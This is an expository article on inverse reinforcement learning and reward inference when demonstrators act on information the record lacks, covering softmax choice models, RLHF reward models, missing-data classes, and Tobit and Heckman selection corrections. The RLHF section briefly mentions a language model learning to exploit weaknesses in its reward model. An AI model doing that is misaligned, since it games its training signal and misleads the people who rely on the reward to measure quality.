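# Inferring goals from choices when the reasons behind some of them are not recorded

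## How goals are inferred from choices, and what a record can leave out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring someone's goal from a record of their choices. The person or system that made the choices is the *demonstrator*, and the analyst or algorithm studying the record is the *learner*. The learner tries to find a *reward function*, which represents the goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first stated the problem formally. They wanted to use IRL to teach machines from examples of skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing.

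Economists were already doing something very similar, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together. In one of its examples, economists estimated what Danish car buyers wanted while the country had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then simulated tax rates that Denmark had never tried. In another, a group fitted route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that looked for clinicians' goals in hospital records of sepsis care, treatment for low blood pressure, and ventilation and sedation in intensive care.

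Much of this work assumes that the record is complete. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) includes this assumption in its definition of the problem, in which the learner perfectly observes every sequence of situations and actions. Hospital databases are rarely close to complete. A doctor might prescribe a drug because of a patient's colour or something the family said, but the database records only the prescription. *Private information* is what the demonstrator knew when choosing that is missing from the record. Understanding how it can mislead a learner requires knowing how the inference works when nothing is missing.

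### From goals to choices and back

Most researchers describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In intensive care the state might be a set of vital signs, the action a drug, and the next state the same vital signs an hour later. Because an action has later consequences as well as immediate ones, its full value in a state is

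$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of being in the next state and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. An ideal decision-maker takes the action with the highest $Q$. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs from rewards to behaviour, and IRL runs the other way.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult for two reasons. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi point out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes all actions equally good. Second, real demonstrators are inconsistent. If two patients with identical charts received different drugs, no reward function that ranks one drug above the other for that chart can make both choices optimal.

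The usual remedy for the inconsistency is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but never certain:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}.$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma$, often called the temperature, sets how random the choices are. Near zero, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action; at very high values all actions become about equally likely. The learner can turn the rule around by taking logarithms:

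$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\sigma}.$$

If a demonstrator takes one action nine times as often as another, the learner infers that the first is better by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in units of $\sigma$. The calculation gives only differences, not absolute values. The units are arbitrary because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the choices unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the common convention of setting the temperature to 1.

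When decisions unfold over many steps, the learner has to separate immediate reward from what follows it. Rawat and Rust describe how the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues does this. The learner guesses how much weight the demonstrator puts on features of an outcome, such as the length of a route. It solves for the softmax behaviour those weights imply, calculates how much of each feature that behaviour would accumulate, and compares the totals with the demonstrations. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the process. The method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes held back for testing.

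One reason to expect people's choices to follow this curve is that people make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the rule as a form of noisy optimality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead justifies the rule by how little it assumes. If the learner knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the softmax distribution is the one that adds no further assumption about how the person chooses.

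Rawat and Rust explain that, in economists' account, the person makes no mistakes. The true reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is private information that the person sees and the analyst does not. The person's choices look random to the analyst because this term is hidden. If the hidden terms follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the softmax rule.

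Softmax IRL does, in a sense, deal with private information, but only a very limited kind. The hidden terms must average zero in every recorded state, have the same spread for every action, and be independent of the terms at earlier decisions. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption and the assumption of independence over time restrictive, and say that economists adopted them largely to keep the computation manageable.

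The softmax rule can also be justified from first principles. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from a small set of axioms. The central axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the relative odds of two actions not depend on which other actions are available. Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for designing artificial agents, does not claim that people obey them, and notes that the independence axiom fails when some of the actions closely resemble each other.

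### Comparing two answers

The same mathematics underlies much of the training of language models. Writing an ideal answer to a prompt is slow work, and choosing the better of two answers is quicker, so developers pay people to compare. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the comparisons into scores. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

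$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\right)}.$$

This is the softmax rule with two options and a temperature of 1. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one leads by $\ln 3$, it has a 75% chance.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of preference data in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. A learner can infer from this comparison that the second answer should score higher, but not whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the fuller reply or the advice to check. The annotator may also have relied on context that the record has no field for.

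Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. They then train a *reward model*, usually a second language model with a numerical output, to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model from the first step. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the language model can learn to produce answers that exploit its weaknesses.

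In 2022 this was the whole recipe. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how developers have since added automatically checkable rewards for tasks such as mathematics, and how several now train separate specialist models and merge them into one. Developers still use human comparisons alongside these methods. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reward model that learns only from human preference data, which the company combines with AI judges and automatic checks. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it takes in several answers together and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each, and the training signal is the probability it gives to a 5. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions "human and synthetic reward signals", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs that crowd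 workers do.

### A clinic that does not record blood pressure

Benac and colleagues give a simple case in which a learner makes a mistake. A clinic has two treatments, A and B. Patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, do better on A, and the rest do better on B. The doctors measure each patient's blood pressure and always prescribe the better treatment, but the dataset doesn't include the measurement.

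A numerical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose A is worth 10 to a patient with low blood pressure and nothing to anyone else, while B is worth 1 to a patient with high blood pressure and nothing to anyone else.

| | Low pressure (25%) | High pressure (75%) | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always give B | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Doctors' practice | 10 | 1 | 3.25 |

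The learner's data show one undifferentiated group of patients, 75% of whom received B. Treatment happens once, so there are no later consequences to account for, and the softmax model gives B a reward advantage over A of $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. But when blood pressure is unknown, giving everyone A earns more than three times the average reward of giving everyone B. A learner that acts on the inferred reward prescribes B to everyone and averages 0.75, while assigning treatments at random in the doctors' proportions averages about 1.19.

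More records make the learner's estimate of 1.1 more precise, but they don't correct it. The standard error is about 0.07 with a thousand patients and about 0.002 with a million.

The error arises because the doctors' choices show which treatment is better more often, but not by how much. B beats A by 1 for three patients in four and loses by 10 for the fourth, so on average it is worse by 1.75. The softmax rule assumes that the hidden terms are Gumbel, which makes the difference between any two of them symmetric around zero, so whichever option is better more often must also have the higher average. The hidden factor in the clinic is lopsided, so this assumption fails. Replacing softmax with another curve would not fix the error, because any rule on which better actions are always more likely leads from a 75% share to the conclusion that B is better.

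The payoffs of 10 and 1 are extreme, and with milder ones the learner's preference for B would do no harm. If A were worth 2 to patients with low blood pressure, giving everyone A would average 0.5, compared with 0.75 for B, and the learner would be correct. Giving everyone A becomes the better choice once A is worth more than 3 to those patients, because they are outnumbered 3 to 1. The dataset is the same in both cases, since doctors who know the blood pressure prescribe A to the same quarter of patients whether it is worth 2 to them or 200.

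The inferred reward is still useful for some purposes. A learner can use it to predict correctly that doctors at this clinic will keep prescribing B to three in four patients, as long as the mix of patients stays the same. But at a clinic where 60% of patients have low blood pressure, the same doctors would prescribe A to 60% of patients, while a learner using the old reward would predict 25%.

Private information can also produce the failure Pitis warns of. If the clinic stocks a second, identical brand of A, and the doctors split their low-pressure patients evenly between the two brands, each brand goes to 12.5% of patients. B's lead over the original brand then rises from $\ln 3$ to $\ln 6$, about 1.8, although neither treatment has changed.

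The records alone do not show that a measurement is missing, because they would look the same if B really were better and a quarter of the doctors' decisions were poor. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. Benac and colleagues, who point out this ambiguity, trust the doctors more, which seems reasonable for experienced clinicians but much less so for, say, hurried annotators.

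### Who knew what

Four different situations can leave a learner with choices it cannot explain, and they call for different responses.

The clinic belongs to the first, in which only the demonstrator had the information, and which is the subject from here on. Benac and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation where an agent turns left or right at a fork according to a hidden signal, and the learner sees only the agent's position. Standard IRL matched almost every action away from the fork but only 67.9% of those at it. They also ran standard IRL on real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. Using 14 clinical variables and the time, it matched 63.2% of the clinicians' choices among four options. Some of that shortfall may reflect bedside assessments that never reached the database. It is hard to tell how much, because clinicians also disagree and make mistakes. In the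 simulation, the researchers knew what was missing because they had hidden it. Much depends on the *recording mechanism*, the process that decides which facts, reasons or choices enter the data. A clinic that never records blood pressure leaves a different gap from one where nurses enter only the readings that alarm them. In the second clinic, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself.

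Sometimes neither the demonstrator nor the learner has the information. If the clinic's pressure gauges are broken, the doctors know no more than the learner. Doctors who know the odds will then give everyone A, and a learner who infers that A is better will be right, because the doctors are maximising the same average that the learner faces. Inference is harder when the hidden fact changes over time and has to be estimated from clues. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study learners that estimate such a hidden state with an imperfect model of how it evolves. They find that the model's errors bias the inferred reward, and that extra preference data cannot remove this bias.

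Sometimes the learner instead has information that the human judge lacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator who cannot check a claim may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The remedy is to give the annotator the missing information, and recovering unrecorded reasons would not help.

The last situation is the easiest to confuse with private information because it can produce the same dataset. Suppose blood pressure has no bearing on the choice. Three quarters of the doctors care most about avoiding side effects and prescribe B, and the others want the fastest recovery and prescribe A. The record again shows 75% B. Some IRL methods explain this variation by fitting several reward functions, one for each type of demonstrator, whereas Benac and colleagues keep a single shared reward and ask how much missing information would account for the variation. A blood-pressure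 reading would settle which drug to prescribe if the doctors shared a goal, but not if they wanted different things, in which case someone would have to decide whose goals count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about RLHF: pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, and the resulting score depends partly on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model.

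## Random and non-random gaps in the record

The clinic that never records blood pressure is an extreme case. More often, the reading is recorded for some patients and not for others. Whether it works to study only the patients with a reading depends on why the others are missing. Gaps that look harmless can severely distort the inferred goal, even though some badly skewed gaps don't affect it.

It also matters whether the record is missing a fact, a reason or a choice. A missing fact is a feature of the situation that the demonstrator knew but the record omits, such as the patient's blood pressure. A reason is missing when, for example, a chart shows both high blood pressure and an earlier bad reaction to A, either of which would explain a prescription for B, but doesn't show which one led the doctor to choose B. A choice is missing when the record contains no trace of the decision, as when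 a doctor considers a treatment, decides against it and enters nothing. A learner who discards every case without a stated reason also discards the choices in those cases, and so turns missing reasons into missing choices.

### Rubin's three classes

Statisticians classify gaps by a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Let $s$ be the recorded situation, $a$ the action, and $u$ a fact that the record sometimes lacks. Let $R$ equal 1 when $u$ is recorded and 0 when it is not.

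Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every case has the same chance of being complete:

$$P(R=1|s,a,u) = c.$$

A scanner that loses one chart page in five, whoever the patient is, leaves gaps like this. Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance varies only with things the record does contain:

$$P(R=1|s,a,u) = P(R=1|s,a).$$

Suppose nurses enter blood pressure for nearly all patients over 65 and for half of the younger ones, and the database has everyone's age. Among patients of the same age, the recorded readings are a fair sample of all readings, so the data are called "missing at random". The name is unfortunate because the gaps follow a strong pattern. If nurses enter only alarming readings, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that the chance that $u$ is recorded depends on $u$ itself, even among cases with the same $s$ and $a$.

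Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's paper does not mention MCAR, and that statisticians have since used MAR in two senses. Rubin applied the condition only to the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later writers apply it to every pattern that could have occurred. This difference led two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, to disagree in print about whether a dataset with nothing missing was missing at random. The formulas above follow the stricter, later usage.

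MAR is useful because it lets a learner leave the recording mechanism out of the calculation. As Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) explain in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, the probability of everything observed splits under MAR into one factor for the facts and choices and another for the recording. If the two factors share no parameters, the learner can fit the first and ignore the second. But this works only if the learner uses all the observed data, including the cases with gaps. Many analysts instead drop every incomplete case, a practice called complete-case analysis. It is the most common way of handling missing data in epidemiology, according to Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015) in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*.

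### When the choice affects what gets written down

Suppose a hospital has a standard protocol. Doctors write down a reason for 80% of their departures from it but for only 10% of their routine choices, since nobody asks them to justify doing the usual thing. A learner who wants to understand the doctors' reasoning keeps only the cases with a stated reason. Let $u$ now be the reason and $R=1$ mean that it is on file. By Bayes' rule, the share of complete cases in which the doctor took action $a$ is

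$$P(a|s,u,R=1) = \frac{P(R=1|s,u,a)\,\pi(a|s,u)}{P(R=1|s,u)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them:

$$\frac{P(a|s,u,R=1)}{P(b|s,u,R=1)} = \frac{\pi(a|s,u)}{\pi(b|s,u)} \times \frac{P(R=1|s,u,a)}{P(R=1|s,u,b)}.$$

The odds of a departure among complete cases are the true odds times the ratio of the recording rate for departures to the rate for routine choices. At this hospital the rates are 80% and 10%, so the odds look eight times as high as they are. If doctors depart from protocol for 100 of 1,000 similar patients, the complete cases contain 80 departures and 90 routine choices. Under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, the full data would show that doctors value following the protocol over departing from it by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The complete cases give $\ln(90/80)$, or about 0.1. This error of $\ln 8$, about 2.1,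 leads the learner to infer that the doctors hardly care about the protocol.

With more than two actions, each action's inferred value shifts by the logarithm of its own recording rate. When decisions involve many steps, the shift applies to the full value $Q$. The error in the immediate reward can then be larger or smaller than $\ln 8$, because the learner's value estimates for later situations are also wrong.

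If the recording rates are the same with and without fever, the learner at this hospital would misjudge how much doctors value the protocol but could still infer how fever affects their choice to leave it. Suppose a fever quadruples the odds that doctors depart from the protocol. The false factor of eight multiplies the odds both with and without fever, so the learner still finds a fourfold effect. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter show that this holds generally for logistic regression, which is the softmax rule with two options. When gaps depend only on the outcome, they bias the baseline but not the other coefficients. Epidemiologists rely on the same result in case-control studies, where they deliberately sample sick people at a much higher rate than healthy ones.

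This protection is easily lost. If doctors explain 80% of departures for feverish patients but only 40% for others, and 10% of routine choices for both, the ratio of recording rates is eight with fever and four without. The fourfold effect of fever then looks eightfold. The protection is also specific to logistic models. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (2019) reports that in linear regression, gaps that depend on the outcome generally bias the other coefficients. A learner who models the size of a dose would therefore lose the protection. Relabelling the doses "high" and "low" and using logistic regression does not restore it. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* (2023) found bias when researchers created a yes-or-no outcome from a continuous measure in this way.

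If doctors record their reasons at these rates regardless of what the reasons are, the unrecorded reasons in this example are missing at random. The database contains every prescription, so the learner can count how often each kind of choice comes with a reason and subtract $\ln 8$. Better still, it can estimate the preference for the protocol from all 1,000 patients. Neither method works if unexplained departures never enter the database, because the learner then can't tell how many departures there were. Two standard remedies, Heckman's selection correction and propensity weighting, both start from a model of what gets recorded.

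### When it does not

The ratio of recording rates equals 1 if the chance of recording does not depend on the action. The equation then reduces to

$$P(a|s,u,R=1) = \pi(a|s,u),$$

and the complete cases show the demonstrator's true choice rule. Nothing in this requires the data to be missing at random. Recording can depend as heavily as it likes on $u$, the very thing that is missing.

Take the blood-pressure clinic again, but let the doctors be slightly inconsistent: they give A to 90% of patients with low pressure and to 10% of the rest. Nurses enter 80% of low readings and 10% of high ones, without regard to the prescription. With 4,000 patients, a quarter of whom have low pressure, the database looks like this:

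| | Low reading on file | High reading on file | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on A | 720 | 30 | 450 |
| Patients on B | 80 | 270 | 2,450 |

The data are missing not at random (MNAR), and the complete cases are very unrepresentative. Among them, 73% of patients have low pressure, compared with 25% of all patients, and 68% are on A, compared with 30%. But A went to 720 of the 800 patients with a low reading on file (90%) and 30 of the 300 with a high one (10%). A learner that fits a separate preference for each level of pressure gets both rates exactly right. It goes wrong only if it uses the complete cases to estimate an average across the whole clinic.

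Imputation gives a less accurate answer here than discarding the 2,900 patients without a reading. It fills each gap with a value predicted from the rest of the record, and the usual versions assume MAR. Among patients on A with a reading, 96% have low pressure, so imputation would assign low pressure to 96% of the 450 without one. In fact, only 180 of those 450 (40%) have it. Once the gaps for B are filled the same way, doctors appear to give A to just 64% of patients with low pressure.

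Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, argue that real data sometimes look like this, using the example of a US health survey that asked about drinking and measured blood pressure. Whether people answered the alcohol question probably depended on how much they drank but, among people who drank the same amount, probably not on their blood pressure. If so, complete-case analysis is valid, while imputation that assumes the data are missing at random (MAR) is not. Complete-case analysis does waste information, and they offer a method that recovers some of it by also modelling how the chance of a complete case varies with the fully observed variables.

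They also note that the assumption is easier to believe when the incomplete variable dates from well before the outcome. This helps in judging records of choices, because a reading that a nurse enters at admission cannot respond to a prescription that the doctor writes an hour later, but a justification that the doctor types afterwards can. The assumption can still fail when the reading comes first. A nurse who is worried about a patient may both enter the reading and warn the doctor. Recording and treatment would then be related through a worry that is not in the database.

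### Why the data cannot settle which case applies

A different explanation fits the six numbers the learner sees at this clinic equally well. Suppose nurses ignore the pressure and enter readings for 62.5% of patients on A and 12.5% of patients on B. Suppose also that 1,792 of the 4,000 patients have low pressure, and that doctors give A to 64% of them and to 2% of the others. This produces exactly the same table, but now the data are MAR, so imputation is correct and using only the complete cases gives misleading results. The inferred advantage of A for a patient with low pressure is about 0.6, compared with 2.2 under the original explanation.

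Molenberghs and colleagues prove that every MNAR model has a MAR rival that fits the observed data equally well. They write the fitted MNAR model as the probability of the observed values and the pattern of gaps, multiplied by the probability of the missing values given both. Only assumptions support the second factor, since nobody saw the missing values. They then replace that factor with the version that MAR implies, which at the clinic means giving unrecorded patients the same mix of pressures as recorded patients on the same drug. The fit stays the same because the first factor has not changed. Researchers have published tests of MAR against MNAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues explain that the result of such a test holds only if the MNAR model it assumes is correct.

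If the chance of a complete case varies with anything on record, the gaps are not MCAR. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter recommend a regression that uses all the fully recorded variables to predict whether a value is missing. They tried it on a study of 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no body mass index on file. The gaps were related to age, sex, route type and flying hours but, after allowing for these, not to whether the person later died, which made complete-case analysis look reasonable. They warn that the check is not conclusive, because several dependencies can cancel out. The check can also link missing values to a variable that doesn't affect whether they are recorded. In the original clinic example, the nurses never look at the prescription, yet patients on A are five times as likely as patients on B to have a reading, because low pressure leads both to a prescription of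 A and to a recorded reading.

Telling the two stories apart requires information from outside the record. If someone measured 100 randomly chosen patients who had no reading, about 7 would have low pressure in the original story and about 34 in its rival. If no one can measure patients later, the learner has to rely on knowing how the staff work.

### Gaps whose cause is known

In robotics, the learner often knows why observations are missing. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes a robot that watches patrollers from a fixed point and tries to learn their preferences so that it can slip past them. The robot sees everything within a limited area and nothing outside it, which researchers call occlusion. Strictly, these gaps are missing not at random (MNAR), because whether the robot can see a position depends on the position.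 But the robot knows the rule, so when a patroller disappears, it can infer that the patroller is somewhere in the hidden area. It also knows how patrollers can move, which limits where they could have gone before they reappear.

The simplest approach compares the demonstrator and the model only on the visible states. Another fills in the gaps by expectation-maximisation. The learner guesses a reward function, works out how probable each possible hidden path would be under it, and averages over those paths to complete the demonstrations. It then fits a new reward function and repeats. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, skip the alternation. For a visible part $Y$ and each possible hidden part $Z$, they compute

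$$P(Y|r) = \sum_Z P(Y,Z|r)$$

and search directly for the reward function $r$ that best balances this probability against prior expectations about rewards.

One test of the method used a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person. People walking past the camera blocked an average of four states in each of the 12 demonstrations, and the vision system was wrong about 30% of the time. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions. With the new method it put 25 in the bin, 23 of them blemished. With expectation-maximisation it put in 26, only 16 of them blemished. Both methods modelled the gaps, so the trial shows that the way of filling them in matters, but it doesn't measure how much a learner would lose by ignoring them.

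Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, compared ignoring the gaps with modelling them. They took 1,832 taxi journeys through a network of 7,288 road links and deleted a random stretch from each. The choice of approach made no visible difference when the chance of losing a link was below 40%. At higher levels, their own method did best. It solves a set of linear equations to find the total probability of getting from one end of a gap to the other, without listing the routes. Expectation-maximisation did worse than ignoring the gaps because, to save time, it considered only short routes across them. These results are reassuring about random gaps, as theory would predict, but they provide little evidence about gaps that depend on the route, such as a lost satellite signal in a tunnel that some drivers go out of their way to use.

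A learner working from hospital records lacks most of the constraints that make occlusion manageable. A hidden taxi must be on one of 7,288 road links and must emerge next to where it was last hidden. If a doctor noticed something at the bedside but did not record it, the learner has no list of possible values for it and no rule connecting it to the next entry in the chart.

### What an ordered test gives away

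In hospital records, the person whose goals the learner wants to infer often also decides what gets measured. Laboratory results exist only for tests that a doctor ordered, and doctors order tests when something concerns them. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how well each of 272 common tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests, having the test ordered was associated with survival regardless of the result, after adjusting for age, sex and race. The association was usually with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, it was with higher survival.

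The timing of an order was informative too. Of patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count were alive after three years. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is very ill. For 174 tests, the timing of the order or the result helped predict survival, and in 118 of these the time of day, the day of the week and the interval since the last test predicted it better than the result. Agniel and colleagues suggest that a 4 am order reflects a physician's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, private information that the record usually does not contain in any other form.

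Their models were deliberately simple, using one test each, and later work suggests that timing adds less when a model has more information. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (2025) predicted deaths within 12 hours in intensive care. Its models were scored by the chance that they rank a patient who dies above one who survives, so 0.5 is guesswork. A model given only how often staff measured each variable and how much data was missing scored 0.76. A model given the actual values scored 0.85, and combining the two gave 0.86, which was not a significant improvement. *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) started with less information, only age and five vital signs. Adding a yes-or-no entry for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests raised the score from 0.831 to 0.849.

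*Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* (2025) takes a finding of this kind as proof that its data are MNAR. A week after surgery, the odds that a doctor had ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were six times as high in patients who developed an infection. That is good evidence that doctors test when they suspect something. But the dataset also records who became infected, and gaps that depend on a recorded variable are compatible with MAR. The MNAR interpretation may well be right, but it relies on knowledge of how doctors behave. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* (2026) relied on the same knowledge when it used complete cases instead of imputing results for tests that nobody had run on patients with sepsis.

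Using only complete cases can also mislead a learner inferring goals, because doctors' suspicion affects both whether they order a test and whether they treat. Suppose that, at a given blood lactate level, half of the patients worry their doctors. The doctors give a drug to 80% of these patients and 20% of the others, so they treat 50% overall. If they order the lactate test for 90% of the worrying patients and 10% of the others, then 74% of the patients with a recorded result received the drug. From these cases, the learner infers a preference for the drug of about 1.0 at that lactate level, although the average over all patients at that level is zero.

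Adding the order and its timing to the recorded situation can help, since they partly stand in for the doctor's suspicion. Agniel and colleagues recommend modelling them explicitly for this reason. They also caution that such a model might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data, because ordering habits differ between hospitals.

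## Correcting for selection by modelling what gets recorded

Agniel and colleagues advise modelling the ordering of a test as well as its result, and economists have long used a similar approach. In the 1970s, labour economists wanted to explain pay but had wages only for people with jobs, and whether someone takes a job depends partly on the wage on offer. They wrote one equation for the wage and another for whether a wage enters the data, and used the second to correct the first. The method can handle data that are missing not at random (MNAR), but it relies on assumptions about cases that nobody observed, and economists have argued for decades about how far to trust those assumptions.

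### Truncation, censoring and selection

Suppose an app invites its users to score a language model's answers. The sample is truncated if the learner gets a file of scores with nothing about the users who left none, and censored if the file also lists those users with a blank in place of the score. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) distinguishes the two by whether the learner can estimate each case's *propensity*, the probability that the case yields a recorded response. It can do so from a censored sample, but needs outside information to do so from a truncated one. Economists also call a single value censored when it is recorded as a limit, as when a scale that stops at 150 kg shows 150 for everyone heavier.

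Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, call selection explicit when the value itself determines whether it is recorded, and incidental when a related quantity determines this.

James Tobin's model of 1958 deals with explicit selection. Tobin studied household spending on durable goods, which, as Amemiya notes in *Tobit Models*, cannot be negative. In any given year many households spend nothing. The model gives each household an underlying inclination to spend, $y^*$, which can fall below zero, although the recorded spending $y$ cannot:

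$$y^* = xb + e, \qquad y = \max(0, y^*).$$

Here $x$ stands for recorded features such as income, $b$ for their weights, and $e$ for a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\tau$. A straight line fitted to all the households is too flat, because the zeros replace a range of negative values. Dropping the zeros doesn't help, because the poorer households that remain have unusually high $e$.

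Tobin's estimator, which economists later named Tobit, keeps every household. A household that spent $y$ contributes the probability density of that amount, $\phi((y-xb)/\tau)/\tau$, and one that spent nothing contributes the probability of an inclination at or below zero, $\Phi(-xb/\tau)$. Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The learner chooses the $b$ and $\tau$ that maximize the product of these contributions.

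Tobit's weakness is that it uses a single equation for both whether a household buys a car and how much it spends. It therefore assumes that whatever makes a household more likely to buy a car also makes it buy a more expensive one. Criminologists face the same issue with prison sentences. Tobit is suitable if judges think of probation as a punishment too mild to reach the threshold for prison, but not if they first decide whether to imprison someone and then decide for how long. According to Bushway and colleagues, no empirical test can prove which description is right.

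### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's model, best known from the version published in 1979, separates the two jobs. The outcome is still $y^* = xb + e$, but the learner sees it only when

$$zg + v > 0,$$

where $z$ contains the recorded features that affect recording, $g$ their weights, and $v$ everything unrecorded that affects it. Both errors average zero over all cases, and $v$ has a standard deviation of 1. In the labour example, $y^*$ is the wage a woman could earn, and the learner sees it only if she works. If something unrecorded, such as ambition, raises both her wage and her chance of working, then $e$ and $v$ are correlated, and the women with recorded wages have above-average $e$.

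To find out how far above average, write $t$ for $zg$. The mean of the recorded values is

$$E[y|x,z,\text{recorded}] = xb + E[e|v > -t].$$

Heckman assumes that $e$ and $v$ are jointly normal. Let $c$ be their covariance. The leftover $w = e - cv$ then has zero covariance with $v$, and for jointly normal variables this makes the two independent. Knowing that $v$ is above $-t$ therefore says nothing about $w$, which still averages zero, so

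$$E[e|v>-t] = c\,E[v|v>-t].$$

All that remains is the average of a standard normal variable above a cut-off:

$$E[v|v>-t] = \frac{\int_{-t}^{\infty} v\,\phi(v)\,dv}{P(v>-t)}.$$

The slope of the normal density at $v$ is $-v\phi(v)$, so the integral equals $\phi(-t)$, which by symmetry is $\phi(t)$. The denominator is $\Phi(t)$, the propensity. The average is therefore

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

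known as the inverse Mills ratio, and the mean of the recorded values is $xb + c\lambda(t)$.

When half the cases are recorded, $t$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is $0.399/0.5$, or about 0.80. When a tenth are, $t$ is about $-1.28$ and $\lambda$ is $0.1755/0.1$, or about 1.75. If the covariance is 1, the mean of the recorded values is too high by $\lambda$. This error falls to about 0.2 when 90% of cases are recorded.

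The formula turns the problem of missing outcomes into one of a missing explanatory variable, which the learner can estimate. The learner first fits a probit model to all the cases, including those with blanks, to predict from $z$ whether a case's value is recorded. It uses this model to calculate $\lambda$ for each recorded case, then runs an ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$ and $\lambda$. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $c$. The learner can instead fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which is more precise if the assumptions hold. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, report that in 1976 the two-step method cost $15 in computing and maximum likelihood cost $700, which helps explain why the two-step method caught on.

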